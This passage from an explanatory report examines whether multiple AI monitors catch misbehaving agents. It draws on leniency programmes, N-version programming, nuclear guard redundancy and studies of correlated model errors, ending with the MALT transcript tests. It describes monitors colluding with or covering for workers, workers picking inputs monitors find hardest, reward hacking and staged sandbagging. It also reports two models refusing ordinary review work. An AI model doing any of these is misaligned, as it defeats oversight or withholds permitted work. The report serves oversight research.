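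The race to confess could disappear between copies of one model. If a copy believes that the other will decide exactly as it does, it need not fear that the other will confess while it stays silent. In the cartel example, the risk of exposure falls back to 20%, and staying silent is again the better choice. Models from different developers have more reason to worry that the other will confess.

A monitor also differs from a cartel member because it has done nothing wrong when it first sees misconduct. Immunity therefore gives it no reason to report, and it would need a positive reward, as in Tirole's model. Leniency matters once the monitor has failed to report something, because without leniency the earlier cover-up gives it a reason to keep covering up.

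### What carries over to AI monitors

Idowu and colleagues propose AI versions of several of these measures. The first agent to report a collusive arrangement would escape penalties, and those that reported later would receive less leniency. Other agents could earn a bounty for reports that an overseer verified. Developers could also use models with different designs and training, and periodically replace the monitors. Idowu and colleagues cite work by Keppo and others in which AI agents colluded less when there were more of them and their algorithms were more varied.

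The proposals are most convincing for pricing algorithms, which developers build to maximise a known quantity. Idowu and colleagues describe a scheme by Banerjee that guarantees revenue to the first algorithm to undercut a collusive price, but only if its rivals retaliate by cutting theirs. Because the algorithms are built to maximise revenue, in theory the guarantee makes each one hurry to cut first, so prices become competitive and nobody has to pay the guarantee.

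Nobody knows what an untrusted language model would value in the same way. It may not want a high score during training, since training can shape its behaviour without making it want the score. A developer could instead promise, for example, to preserve the model or to devote resources to a goal it has expressed, but a misaligned model's stated goals may not be its real ones. If the monitor wants the worker's plan to succeed, the reward has to outweigh that as well as any bribe. If the plan's success is worth v to the monitor, the earlier condition becomes qR > kB + v. When the monitor is a copy that shares the worker's goal, v could be large even if k and B are zero.

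The monitor would also have to believe the offer. An employee can sue over a broken contract, and a cartel member can check how the authorities treated members who confessed earlier. A model depends on a developer that can retrain or delete it, and it may suspect that the situation is a test. Developers could build a reputation by publicly keeping their promises, but a model would have to learn of that record and believe it applied to its own case.

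Idowu and colleagues acknowledge several other difficulties:

- Agents might file false reports against competitors, or take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards.
- An AI's evidence may be an opaque summary or a probability, which is harder to verify than a company's emails.
- Developers can easily copy, modify or reset a model, so penalties that depend on a lasting identity may not deter it.
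- Colluding agents might learn to punish the ones that report them.
- A model may have learned to collude without representing what it does as collusion, in which case it has nothing to confess.

False reports matter particularly because human reviewers have limited time. Rewarding every flag would encourage monitors to flag everything, so the developer would have to reward only reports that people confirmed. The monitor might then have little incentive to report misconduct that it understood but could not easily prove to a person. A company would want a more capable monitor partly to catch such cases.

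The stakes also limit how well rewards for informing can work. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a few children who govern a city of sociopaths by paying them to inform on one another. The payments stop working once the sociopaths can take the treasure for themselves. This analogy assumes AIs strong enough to seize whatever their developers could offer, which takes much more ability than hiding a faulty code change. A reward might well get weaker AIs to report ordinary misconduct, but it might not outweigh a plan that would give the monitor far more. This is one reason the probability of collusion may rise with the stakes.

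## What redundancy in software and nuclear safety has shown

Engineers were combining imperfect checks long before anyone used AI monitors. They call the practice redundancy, which means that if one part of a system fails, another can do its job. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed giving the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them produced, as Downer recounts in *When Failure is an Option* (2009).

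Redundancy also gives engineers a way to argue that a system is safe. American regulators require that each safety-critical part of an airliner fail no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, so nobody can confirm the figure by running the part. Engineers instead test components separately and multiply their failure rates, which is valid only if the components fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence between separately written programs at such low failure rates either.

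Duplicates help when parts wear out at different times, but not when they share a design mistake. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5 in 1996, the guidance computer shut down because its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The backup ran the same software and shut down too, and the rocket broke up.

One remedy for software faults is N-version programming, in which different people write separate versions of a program and a majority vote among the versions decides the output. Its supporters assumed that programs written independently would also fail independently.

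### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to read radar data, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that the tests would not filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

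Knight and Leveson's programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed number was about 100 standard deviations above what independence predicts, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), and the programs again failed together far more often than independence predicts.

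One pair of programs shows how large the effect could be. A program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from California failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. Their error correlation, calculated with the joint-miss formula, was only 0.22. Because both programs failed so rarely, that was enough to make joint failures about 150 times as common as if the failures had been independent.

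Some students had made the same mistake in reasoning. One condition required checking whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. All the shared faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so having the same teacher cannot explain the pattern.

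### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, a computer scientist at UCLA who had helped develop N-version programming, and three former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990).

The critics argued that the experiment had measured careless classroom programming, and that 200 tests were far too few for safety-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had also done their own testing, and that their programs failed on an average of only 700 inputs per million. The two researchers also knew of no evidence that better testing removes shared faults in particular. A 1988 study by Shimeall and Leveson had found that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that cause programs to fail together.

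Avizienis and colleagues also pointed to their own project, in which six teams each wrote the same program in a different language. They had removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. But counting identical faults does not measure how often programs fail together. In Knight and Leveson's programs, some joint failures came from different mistakes in unrelated parts of the code. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities did measure joint failures, and it also found that the programs did not fail independently. One of the critics, John Kelly, had worked on that study.

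A third objection was that the students' six-page specification described too small a problem for their solutions to differ much. The UCLA project's specification was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson replied that theirs was short because it covered only what the program should do, while the longer one also prescribed algorithms, which would have made the programs more alike.

Finally, the critics said that joint failures matter only if the programs give the same wrong answer, since different answers would show up as a disagreement in the vote. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has still failed if it produces no answer when one is needed. The objection has some force where the system can safely stop, but it gives little reassurance to a company using AI monitors. A monitor either flags a transcript or passes it, so two monitors that miss the same harmful transcript always give the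 same wrong answer.

Critics of Knight and Leveson never showed that separately written programs fail independently. But Knight and Leveson's claim was narrow. They had studied one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and did not conclude that N-version programming was useless.

### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a 1985 NASA memorandum by Eckhardt and Lee, explained how programs could fail together even if their programmers never communicated, because some inputs may be harder than others for every programmer to handle correctly.

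Imagine all the programs that programmers might write for a given specification, and let θ (the Greek letter theta) be the share of them that fail on a particular input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the value expected under independence. The second measures how much difficulty varies between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

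Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, so that no program fails on them, and 10% are hard, so that half of all programs do:

- One program fails: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05
- Both programs fail: 0.9 × 0² + 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025

If the two programs, which each fail at a rate of 0.05, failed independently, they would fail together at a rate of 0.05², or 0.0025. They fail together ten times as often as that, and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, even though neither programmer influenced the other.

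Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many more programs could be needed when some inputs are harder than others, using a hypothetical spread of difficulty in which the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with uneven difficulty it would take seventeen programs.

Adding programs can make a majority vote less reliable. On an input that defeats 60% of programs, a single program has a 60% chance of failing, a majority vote of three has a 65% chance, and larger groups come closer to certain failure. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how common such inputs are, but thought it might be very unlikely that such inputs would make a whole system less reliable than a single program.

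Their result assumes that both programs come from the same population. If the second comes from programmers who use a different method, the variance in the formula becomes the covariance between the inputs' difficulty under the two methods, which can be negative. In the example, if programs written with the second method could fail only on a different tenth of the inputs, the two programs would never fail together. Separate authors are therefore less valuable than methods that tend to produce failures on different inputs.

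### How an extra check can make a system less safe

In the earlier calculation, adding a monitor never lowered detection because the second monitor could not remove the first one's flags. A physical backup, however, can interfere with the rest of the system. At the Fermi nuclear reactor in Michigan, an emergency safety device broke off and blocked the flow of coolant to the core.

In a hypothetical example from Downer, each engine on an aircraft has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft, and the aircraft can fly on a single engine. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8%. With four, it is about 3.9%, because the extra engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing all power. Boeing used the same reasoning, with much lower failure rates, to argue that its 777 was safer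 with two engines.

Redundant systems also need something to detect a failure and switch to the backup. Engineers can't keep duplicating that component, because each set of duplicates would need another component to manage it. A company with two AI monitors likewise needs software to combine their flags and send them to reviewers, and a fault in that software could disable both monitors.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the US government to post more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He identified three ways this could happen, in passages that Farnam Street quotes in *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. One is a common-mode error, in which a single fault disables every component, as when one engine explodes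 and destroys the others.

The second is shirking. Unlike a spare engine, a guard may do less work because there are others to do it. Researchers have found a similar problem in teams of AI agents.

The third is overcompensation, or taking more risks because a backup exists. The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986 after two rubber O-rings, both affected by the cold, failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers had warned that cold weather might affect the first ring, and four senior managers at the manufacturer supported a delay until a NASA official reminded them that there was a second ring. The managers' own statements support Sagan's reading, though others have blamed pressure to launch on schedule or NASA's rules for accepting risk. A company would run a similar risk if it gave its agents wider access because a second monitor was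 watching them.

It is harder to say how much these effects matter. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, pointed out that there were no public data on their strength and that Sagan's results depended on assumed numbers. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with models in which each extra guard lowers the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if the guards otherwise act independently.

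| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points per extra guard | Bunn: minus 15% per extra guard | Bunn: minus 5% per extra guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's version implies that six guards would protect a site no better than none, which is hard to believe. Bunn's versions are more plausible, but they are also assumptions. Bunn noted that guards who feel outnumbered may run away, so adding guards could make each one more effective. In all three models the second guard helps, and they differ mostly in how soon to stop adding more.

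### The guard who is also an insider

Sagan's common-mode errors include a guard who secretly works for the attackers. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance. If one insider is enough to let the attackers in, hiring more guards increases the danger.

In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms and found that infiltration could make security fall as a site hired more guards. Shirking made this worse, but overcompensation alone did not cause security to fall as guards were added. The model assumes that infiltration becomes easier when a force outgrows its supervision, so it shows only that infiltration could make extra guards counterproductive.

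Bunn replied that a larger force can also cope better with an insider. It has enough people to require two at every critical task, as the United States does when handling nuclear weapons. A force of twenty has less than a 2% chance of including two or more insiders, and they would also have to be on duty together. In a fight, one insider among twenty guards also does less harm than one among five.

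This protection depends on the guards having independent loyalties. In 1984 two Sikh bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister, Indira Gandhi, who had ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists earlier that year. Bunn and Sagan use the case in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* to show how organisations can overestimate the loyalty of carefully selected staff. A two-person rule gives little protection when both people have the same motive, and copies of one AI model could fail together in the same way.

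### Where redundancy has worked

Redundancy has improved reliability even when failures were not independent. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, groups of three programs failed on about 40 inputs per million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the expected rate for the groups would have been about one per million. In the NASA study, using three programs reduced the failure rate from 6,000 per million to 200. Both improvements are large, but the resulting failure rates are still far above the once-in-a-billion standard for aircraft.

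Redundancy works better when the components depend on different information. An aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite, so a problem with one source may not affect the others. Even then, the components share an environment. In 1982 a cloud of volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, which the industry had thought practically impossible. Maintenance can also link components. On one Lockheed aircraft, several engines failed because the same staff had serviced all three and left out the same seals. Downer concludes that diverse designs are safer than identical copies, but less safe than fully independent ones would be.

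A safe way to respond to disagreement also helps. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two programs controlled the signals, and if they disagreed, the lights turned red. The Airbus A310 disconnected the automatic control of its wing flaps when two programs disagreed, because the crew could still fly and land without it. Neither system had to determine which program was right. Similarly, a company can pause an agent when its monitors disagree, if the pause does no harm and people have time to investigate. But pausing on disagreement won't stop a harmful act that both monitors approve.

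Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers look for causes that could disable several components at once and change the design to remove those causes, rather than relying on chance to make components fail differently. Bunn similarly recommended using mock attacks to measure how well guard forces of different sizes perform. These exercises have exposed weaknesses, but the guards know when one is taking place, so the exercises may not show how much they shirk at other times.

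### Honest failures and deliberate attacks

Most of these mechanisms undermine redundancy without anyone intending it. Programmers make the same mistakes on hard inputs, exploding engines damage the engines beside them, guards leave work to one another, and managers take risks because they trust a backup. Only the disloyal guard deliberately subverts the system, as a colluding AI monitor would.

An attacker can nevertheless exploit the failures of honest monitors. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive at random, but a worker trying to cause harm could choose the ones that its monitors find hardest. In the example with easy and hard inputs, two programs fail together on 2.5% of random inputs. If an attacker picked only hard inputs, the programs would fail together 25% of the time.

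## Experiments on whether different models make the same mistakes

Language models have more in common than the students in Knight and Leveson's experiment did, because they learn from much of the same public text and their developers use similar training methods. Researchers measure how much the models' mistakes overlap by giving many models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers.

### Wrong answers in common

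In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. The data covered 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on about 14,000 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, the researchers looked only at questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. This keeps accuracy from distorting the comparison, since two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right.

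When two models both answered a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would produce a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face the average was 42%, but random choice would produce a match 13% of the time because most questions had ten options.

Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two. A company that paired them for variety would have gained almost nothing.

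In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared a sample of the ratings with their own. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the deviations from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure probably overstates how much error the models share, because when a human rating was wrong, all the models would appear to err in the same direction.

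The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to monitors, because they can only flag a transcript or pass it. The important quantity for monitors is how often two of them are wrong about the same transcript, which the figure doesn't measure.

### Why more accurate models share more errors

Kim and colleagues also estimated which features of two models made their wrong answers more likely to match. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company raised the match rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered far more. When two models were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their wrong answers matched about 74% of the time, even if they came from different companies.

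A second group of researchers found the same trend with a different measure. Accurate models agree often by chance, so any measure of similarity has to correct for accuracy. On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and err independently will agree on 82% of the questions, because both are right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Two models that are right 60% of the time will agree on 52%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract this chance agreement:

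similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. If both pairs in the example agreed on 91% of questions, the more accurate pair would score 0.5 and the less accurate pair 0.81. The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigns to every option, instead of only its top choice.

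Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models, comparing each one with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The data came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence.

Question difficulty probably explains little of the trend for more accurate models to make more similar mistakes. Accurate models may mostly miss harder questions that have a tempting wrong answer, while weaker models guess more, which scatters their errors. But Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

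Some of the shared errors are correct answers that were marked wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 models had missed. On one, every model chose the same answer, and on six more, 36 of the 37 did. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. Faulty answer keys would affect accurate models most, because a larger share of their recorded mistakes would be correct answers.

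Stronger models can still be better partners than weaker ones, even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose that two monitors each miss 30% of harmful transcripts and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. About 15% of harmful transcripts will get past both. If two better monitors each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, only 5.5% will get past both. However, the second of the better monitors catches only 45% of what the first misses, whereas an independent monitor with the same miss rate would catch 90%.

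### Judges and models that resemble them

Shared mistakes also affect how one model grades another. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge, without an answer key, the free-text answers that 39 models had given to about 8,700 questions. The 39 models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, and the researchers used those answers to measure each model's actual accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

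One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being graded, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

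The judges may have favoured similar models only because they shared those models' mistakes. A judge that would get a question wrong will accept the same wrong answer from any model, and a similar model gives more of those answers. Kim and colleagues found this pattern on HELM, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that they would have given too. They also underrated more accurate models because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. A weak monitor checking a strong worker could likewise pass harmful steps it does not recognise as harmful and flag harmless steps it does not understand.

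Similar wording may also play a part. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four model families it tested favoured answers from their own family, and linked much of the effect to how probable the judge found the text. Goel and colleagues' evidence is also only correlational. To show that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability, which nobody yet knows how to do.

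### Two models checking the same claims

The experiment by Gorbett and colleagues is closer to monitoring, because it measures how often two models accept the same false claim. They tested 15 models from five families, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and examine them. The largest had over 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. The claims came from five datasets and included simple comparisons of two numbers and statements about popular misconceptions, short passages and film reviews.

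The researchers obtained each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They used two types, mass-mean and logistic, which draw the line between true and false differently.

The average pair of models falsely agreed on 9.1% of the false claims with mass-mean probes and 13.3% with text answers, after an adjustment so that both methods accepted the same share of claims. Almost all of the improvement came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were no less correlated than those of the text answers (0.28 against 0.25).

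Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with mass-mean probes, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The joint-miss formula shows how a clear drop in correlation can make so little difference. Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims, which is close to the average with mass-mean probes:

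- At a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time.
- A partner with a correlation of 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%.
- If that partner accepts 23% of false claims instead of 20%, the figure is 9.0%, and half of the benefit is gone.
- If the correlation stays at 0.36 but both models accept only 15% of false claims, the figure is 6.8%.

A small difference in accuracy can therefore cancel much of the gain from pairing less similar models, and something like this happened in the experiment. Two of the five families had only one model each, so those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, mixed and same-family pairs had almost the same error rates. False agreement was then about one point lower for mixed pairs with mass-mean probes and no lower with logistic probes. Among models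 of similar size, even the drop in correlation was too small to distinguish from chance.

False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% depending on the pair and the dataset, a much wider spread than that between the family averages. When the more accurate model in a pair made an error, the other model disagreed with it about two fifths of the time on average. A company choosing a second monitor would learn more by testing particular pairs of models on its own kind of material than by checking who developed them.

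### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. A company monitoring its agents usually doesn't know which of the passed transcripts were harmful. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial solution that uses contradictions.

Researchers give each model two opposite statements separately, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both statements, they have made the same mistake, and researchers can detect this without knowing the right answer.

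Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs of statements. In 10 pairs they both accept the false statement, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The company can count the 6, so it knows that the false-agreement rate is at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepted only the false statement, which looks to the company like a correct and consistent answer.

The method reveals more false agreement when models contradict themselves more often. With text answers, it exposed 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. With probes, the range was 5% to 77%. Finding few contradictions is not reassuring by itself, because a very consistent model rarely contradicts itself even when it is wrong.

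A company could test its monitors by asking each one, in separate sessions, whether an agent's action was authorised and whether it was unauthorised. If two monitors answered yes to both questions, they would share an error. The method would be of little use against collusion, because a monitor covering for the agent could keep its answers consistent.

Gorbett and colleagues also ranked the claims that both models accepted by how narrowly the probes had accepted them. Among the tenth with the narrowest margins, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all the accepted claims. If that held for transcripts, staff with time to read only a few passed cases would find more problems by starting with the narrowest passes than by choosing at random. But measuring the margins requires access to a model's internal activity, which a company normally lacks for another developer's model.

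### How independent panels are

Larger panels also have this problem. Kohli tested the same nine judges on four tasks, and they were equivalent to at most 2.5 independent votes on each. On three of the tasks, the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| How one sentence bears on another, first set | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
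| How one sentence bears on another, second set | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation fits better | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two answers is better | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The comparison makes the best judge look slightly better than it is, because Kohli could identify it only after seeing the results. But a company with labelled test cases could identify a good judge in the same way.

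Rewording the prompt barely changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised it, from 0.39 to 0.46 on the first task. Giving more weight to the better judges, or using other established ways to combine votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

Some of the overlap may come from ambiguous items, on which people disagreed too. But when Kohli looked only at items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges still counted as just 2.7 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would count as four to six votes on the three tasks with human labels. That comparison favours people because they also supplied the answer key.

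Mixing model families helped a little in other studies as well. The table gives average error correlations from Kohli's first task, the product labels in *SynthAVE*, and two sets of questions that Chen asked 15 models.

| Test | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence comparison | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

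The gap is widest for product labels, probably because that panel included the same models with different prompts. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.60, higher than the correlation for either pair from the same company. Removing Gemini made the panel more accurate. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

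### Evidence that a second model finds different faults

With a correlation of 0.4, two models still make many mistakes that they don't share. The best single model answered 85% of Chen's harder questions correctly, but at least one of the 15 models was right on 97% of them. The other models together therefore answered most of the questions that the best one missed. A few of those answers were probably lucky guesses, though, and a monitor that guesses which transcripts to flag also produces false alarms.

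In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviewers on work similar to what agents produce. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean (ten of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts), then planted five errors in each. The reviewers were Claude in a fresh session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and two of Google's Gemini 2.5 models.

One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude found 64, or 42.7%. The estimate of the 14-point gain is imprecise because there were only 30 pieces of work, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7 to 22 points.

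The mixed pair's misses were not independent either. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common, so both missed the same 65. Independent reviewers with the same miss rates would both have missed about 54. The joint-miss formula gives an error correlation of about 0.31, similar to many in the other studies. The second model was useful despite the correlation because each reviewer missed more than half of the errors, which left many for the other to find.

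GPT-5.4 may also have helped mainly because it was a better reviewer. Given only the finished work, it found 40% of the errors in an average session, while Claude found 27%. On the 29 pieces for which all the reviews succeeded, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 52% of the errors and the mixed pair found 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest Gemini model found 24% on its own, less than Claude. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from using a different model and how much came from using a more capable one.

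Its records have problems too. Claude's reviews survive only as files that an AI tool transcribed, not as the original output. Song threw out one run in which Claude reviewed its own work in the original session, because most of the findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. That run was not part of the main comparison, but it makes the remaining Claude records harder to trust. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and Song has no record of which folder that was.

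The scoring may have exaggerated the gain. A program decided whether a reviewer had found a planted error, partly by looking for words from a Korean description of it. In the run behind the main result, 20 of Claude's 30 reviews were in English, so Claude may have lost credit for errors it had found. Results also varied between runs, with Claude finding 56 errors in one, 37 in another and 29 in the third. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found between 45% and 57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found between 30% and 43%.

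A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song sorted the false alarms by keyword, without checking the results, and attributed about 9% of those from the GPT and Gemini models to gaps in what the models knew. Most of these were complaints that a real tool or feature did not exist. A monitor from another developer could similarly waste reviewers' time by flagging tools released after its training.

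### From test questions to agents

Apart from Song's reviews, these experiments mostly tested short answers to fixed questions. An agent's transcript is far longer, and a monitor can miss a harmful step anywhere in it. Two monitors might overlook the same well-hidden step or lose track in different places, so the correlation between their errors could be higher or lower than on short questions. Kohli warns that the correlation may also differ in code review.

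There are some reasons to expect more overlap. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without listing possible answers, all the models failed on the same 12.7% of them, a larger share than in the multiple-choice version. Gorbett and colleagues used claims from existing datasets and expect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written, which is what a monitor does. If the worker mistakenly judges a dangerous command to be safe and explains why, a similar monitor may accept the explanation.

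None of the experiments tested collusion. The models had no stake in whether a false claim passed, and no worker chose actions that its monitors would find hard to judge. Two models could cover for each other, or report misconduct whenever they recognise it, whether or not they make the same mistakes on a quiz. Mixing model families does little to reduce unintentional shared errors, so the stronger reason to use a monitor from another developer may be that it is less likely than a copy of the worker to share the worker's goals.

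## Tests of how well models judge agents' behaviour, including their own

Agents' transcripts, unlike quiz questions, don't come with an answer key, so researchers who want to measure how well models monitor agents first need people to read transcripts and decide which ones show misbehaviour. METR (2025) published a large collection of transcripts reviewed in this way, called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts).

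### Accuracy on labelled transcripts

MALT contains 10,919 transcripts in which 21 models worked on 403 software and research tasks. METR's staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts by hand, and METR tested monitors only on those. The tests covered reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a task or its scoring instead of doing the work, and sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could, for example to hide a dangerous ability.

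METR found 103 natural cases of reward hacking, partly by investigating unusual scores. It found no natural cases of severe sandbagging, so its researchers instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove any mention of the instruction from the written reasoning. These staged runs make up most of the labelled misbehaviour.

Each monitor gave a transcript a score from 0 to 10. METR summarised the scores using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad transcript a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-alarm rate of at most about 5% during an evaluation. At a 5%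 rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson reran the tests in October 2026 with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had used, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking but still only about 80% of the sandbagging.

One likely reason sandbagging remained hard to detect is that it can leave no trace in the agent's actions, and even a more capable monitor cannot find evidence that isn't in the transcript. When METR hid the agents' written reasoning, monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging but not noticeably worse at detecting reward hacking, which usually shows up in the code.

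These detection rates may overstate how well monitors would do in real use. METR warns that its staged examples are often obvious, and that skilful sandbagging could look just like the work of a weaker model. Monitors also missed some obvious cases. When one agent altered the clock that timed its program, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the transcript a suspicion score of 0, with the explanation that the agent had made only valid improvements. But METR put little effort into improving its instructions to the monitors, and expects that better instructions and further training would help.

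Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that different wording would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's instructions almost unchanged so that the results would be comparable. A refusal is easier to notice than a miss, provided the company's software doesn't treat a missing verdict as a pass.

### When misbehaviour is rare

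An auditor that catches 80% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones will raise mostly false alarms if misbehaviour is rare. If it reads a million transcripts, of which 1,000 are bad, it will correctly flag about 800 and wrongly flag about 50,000.

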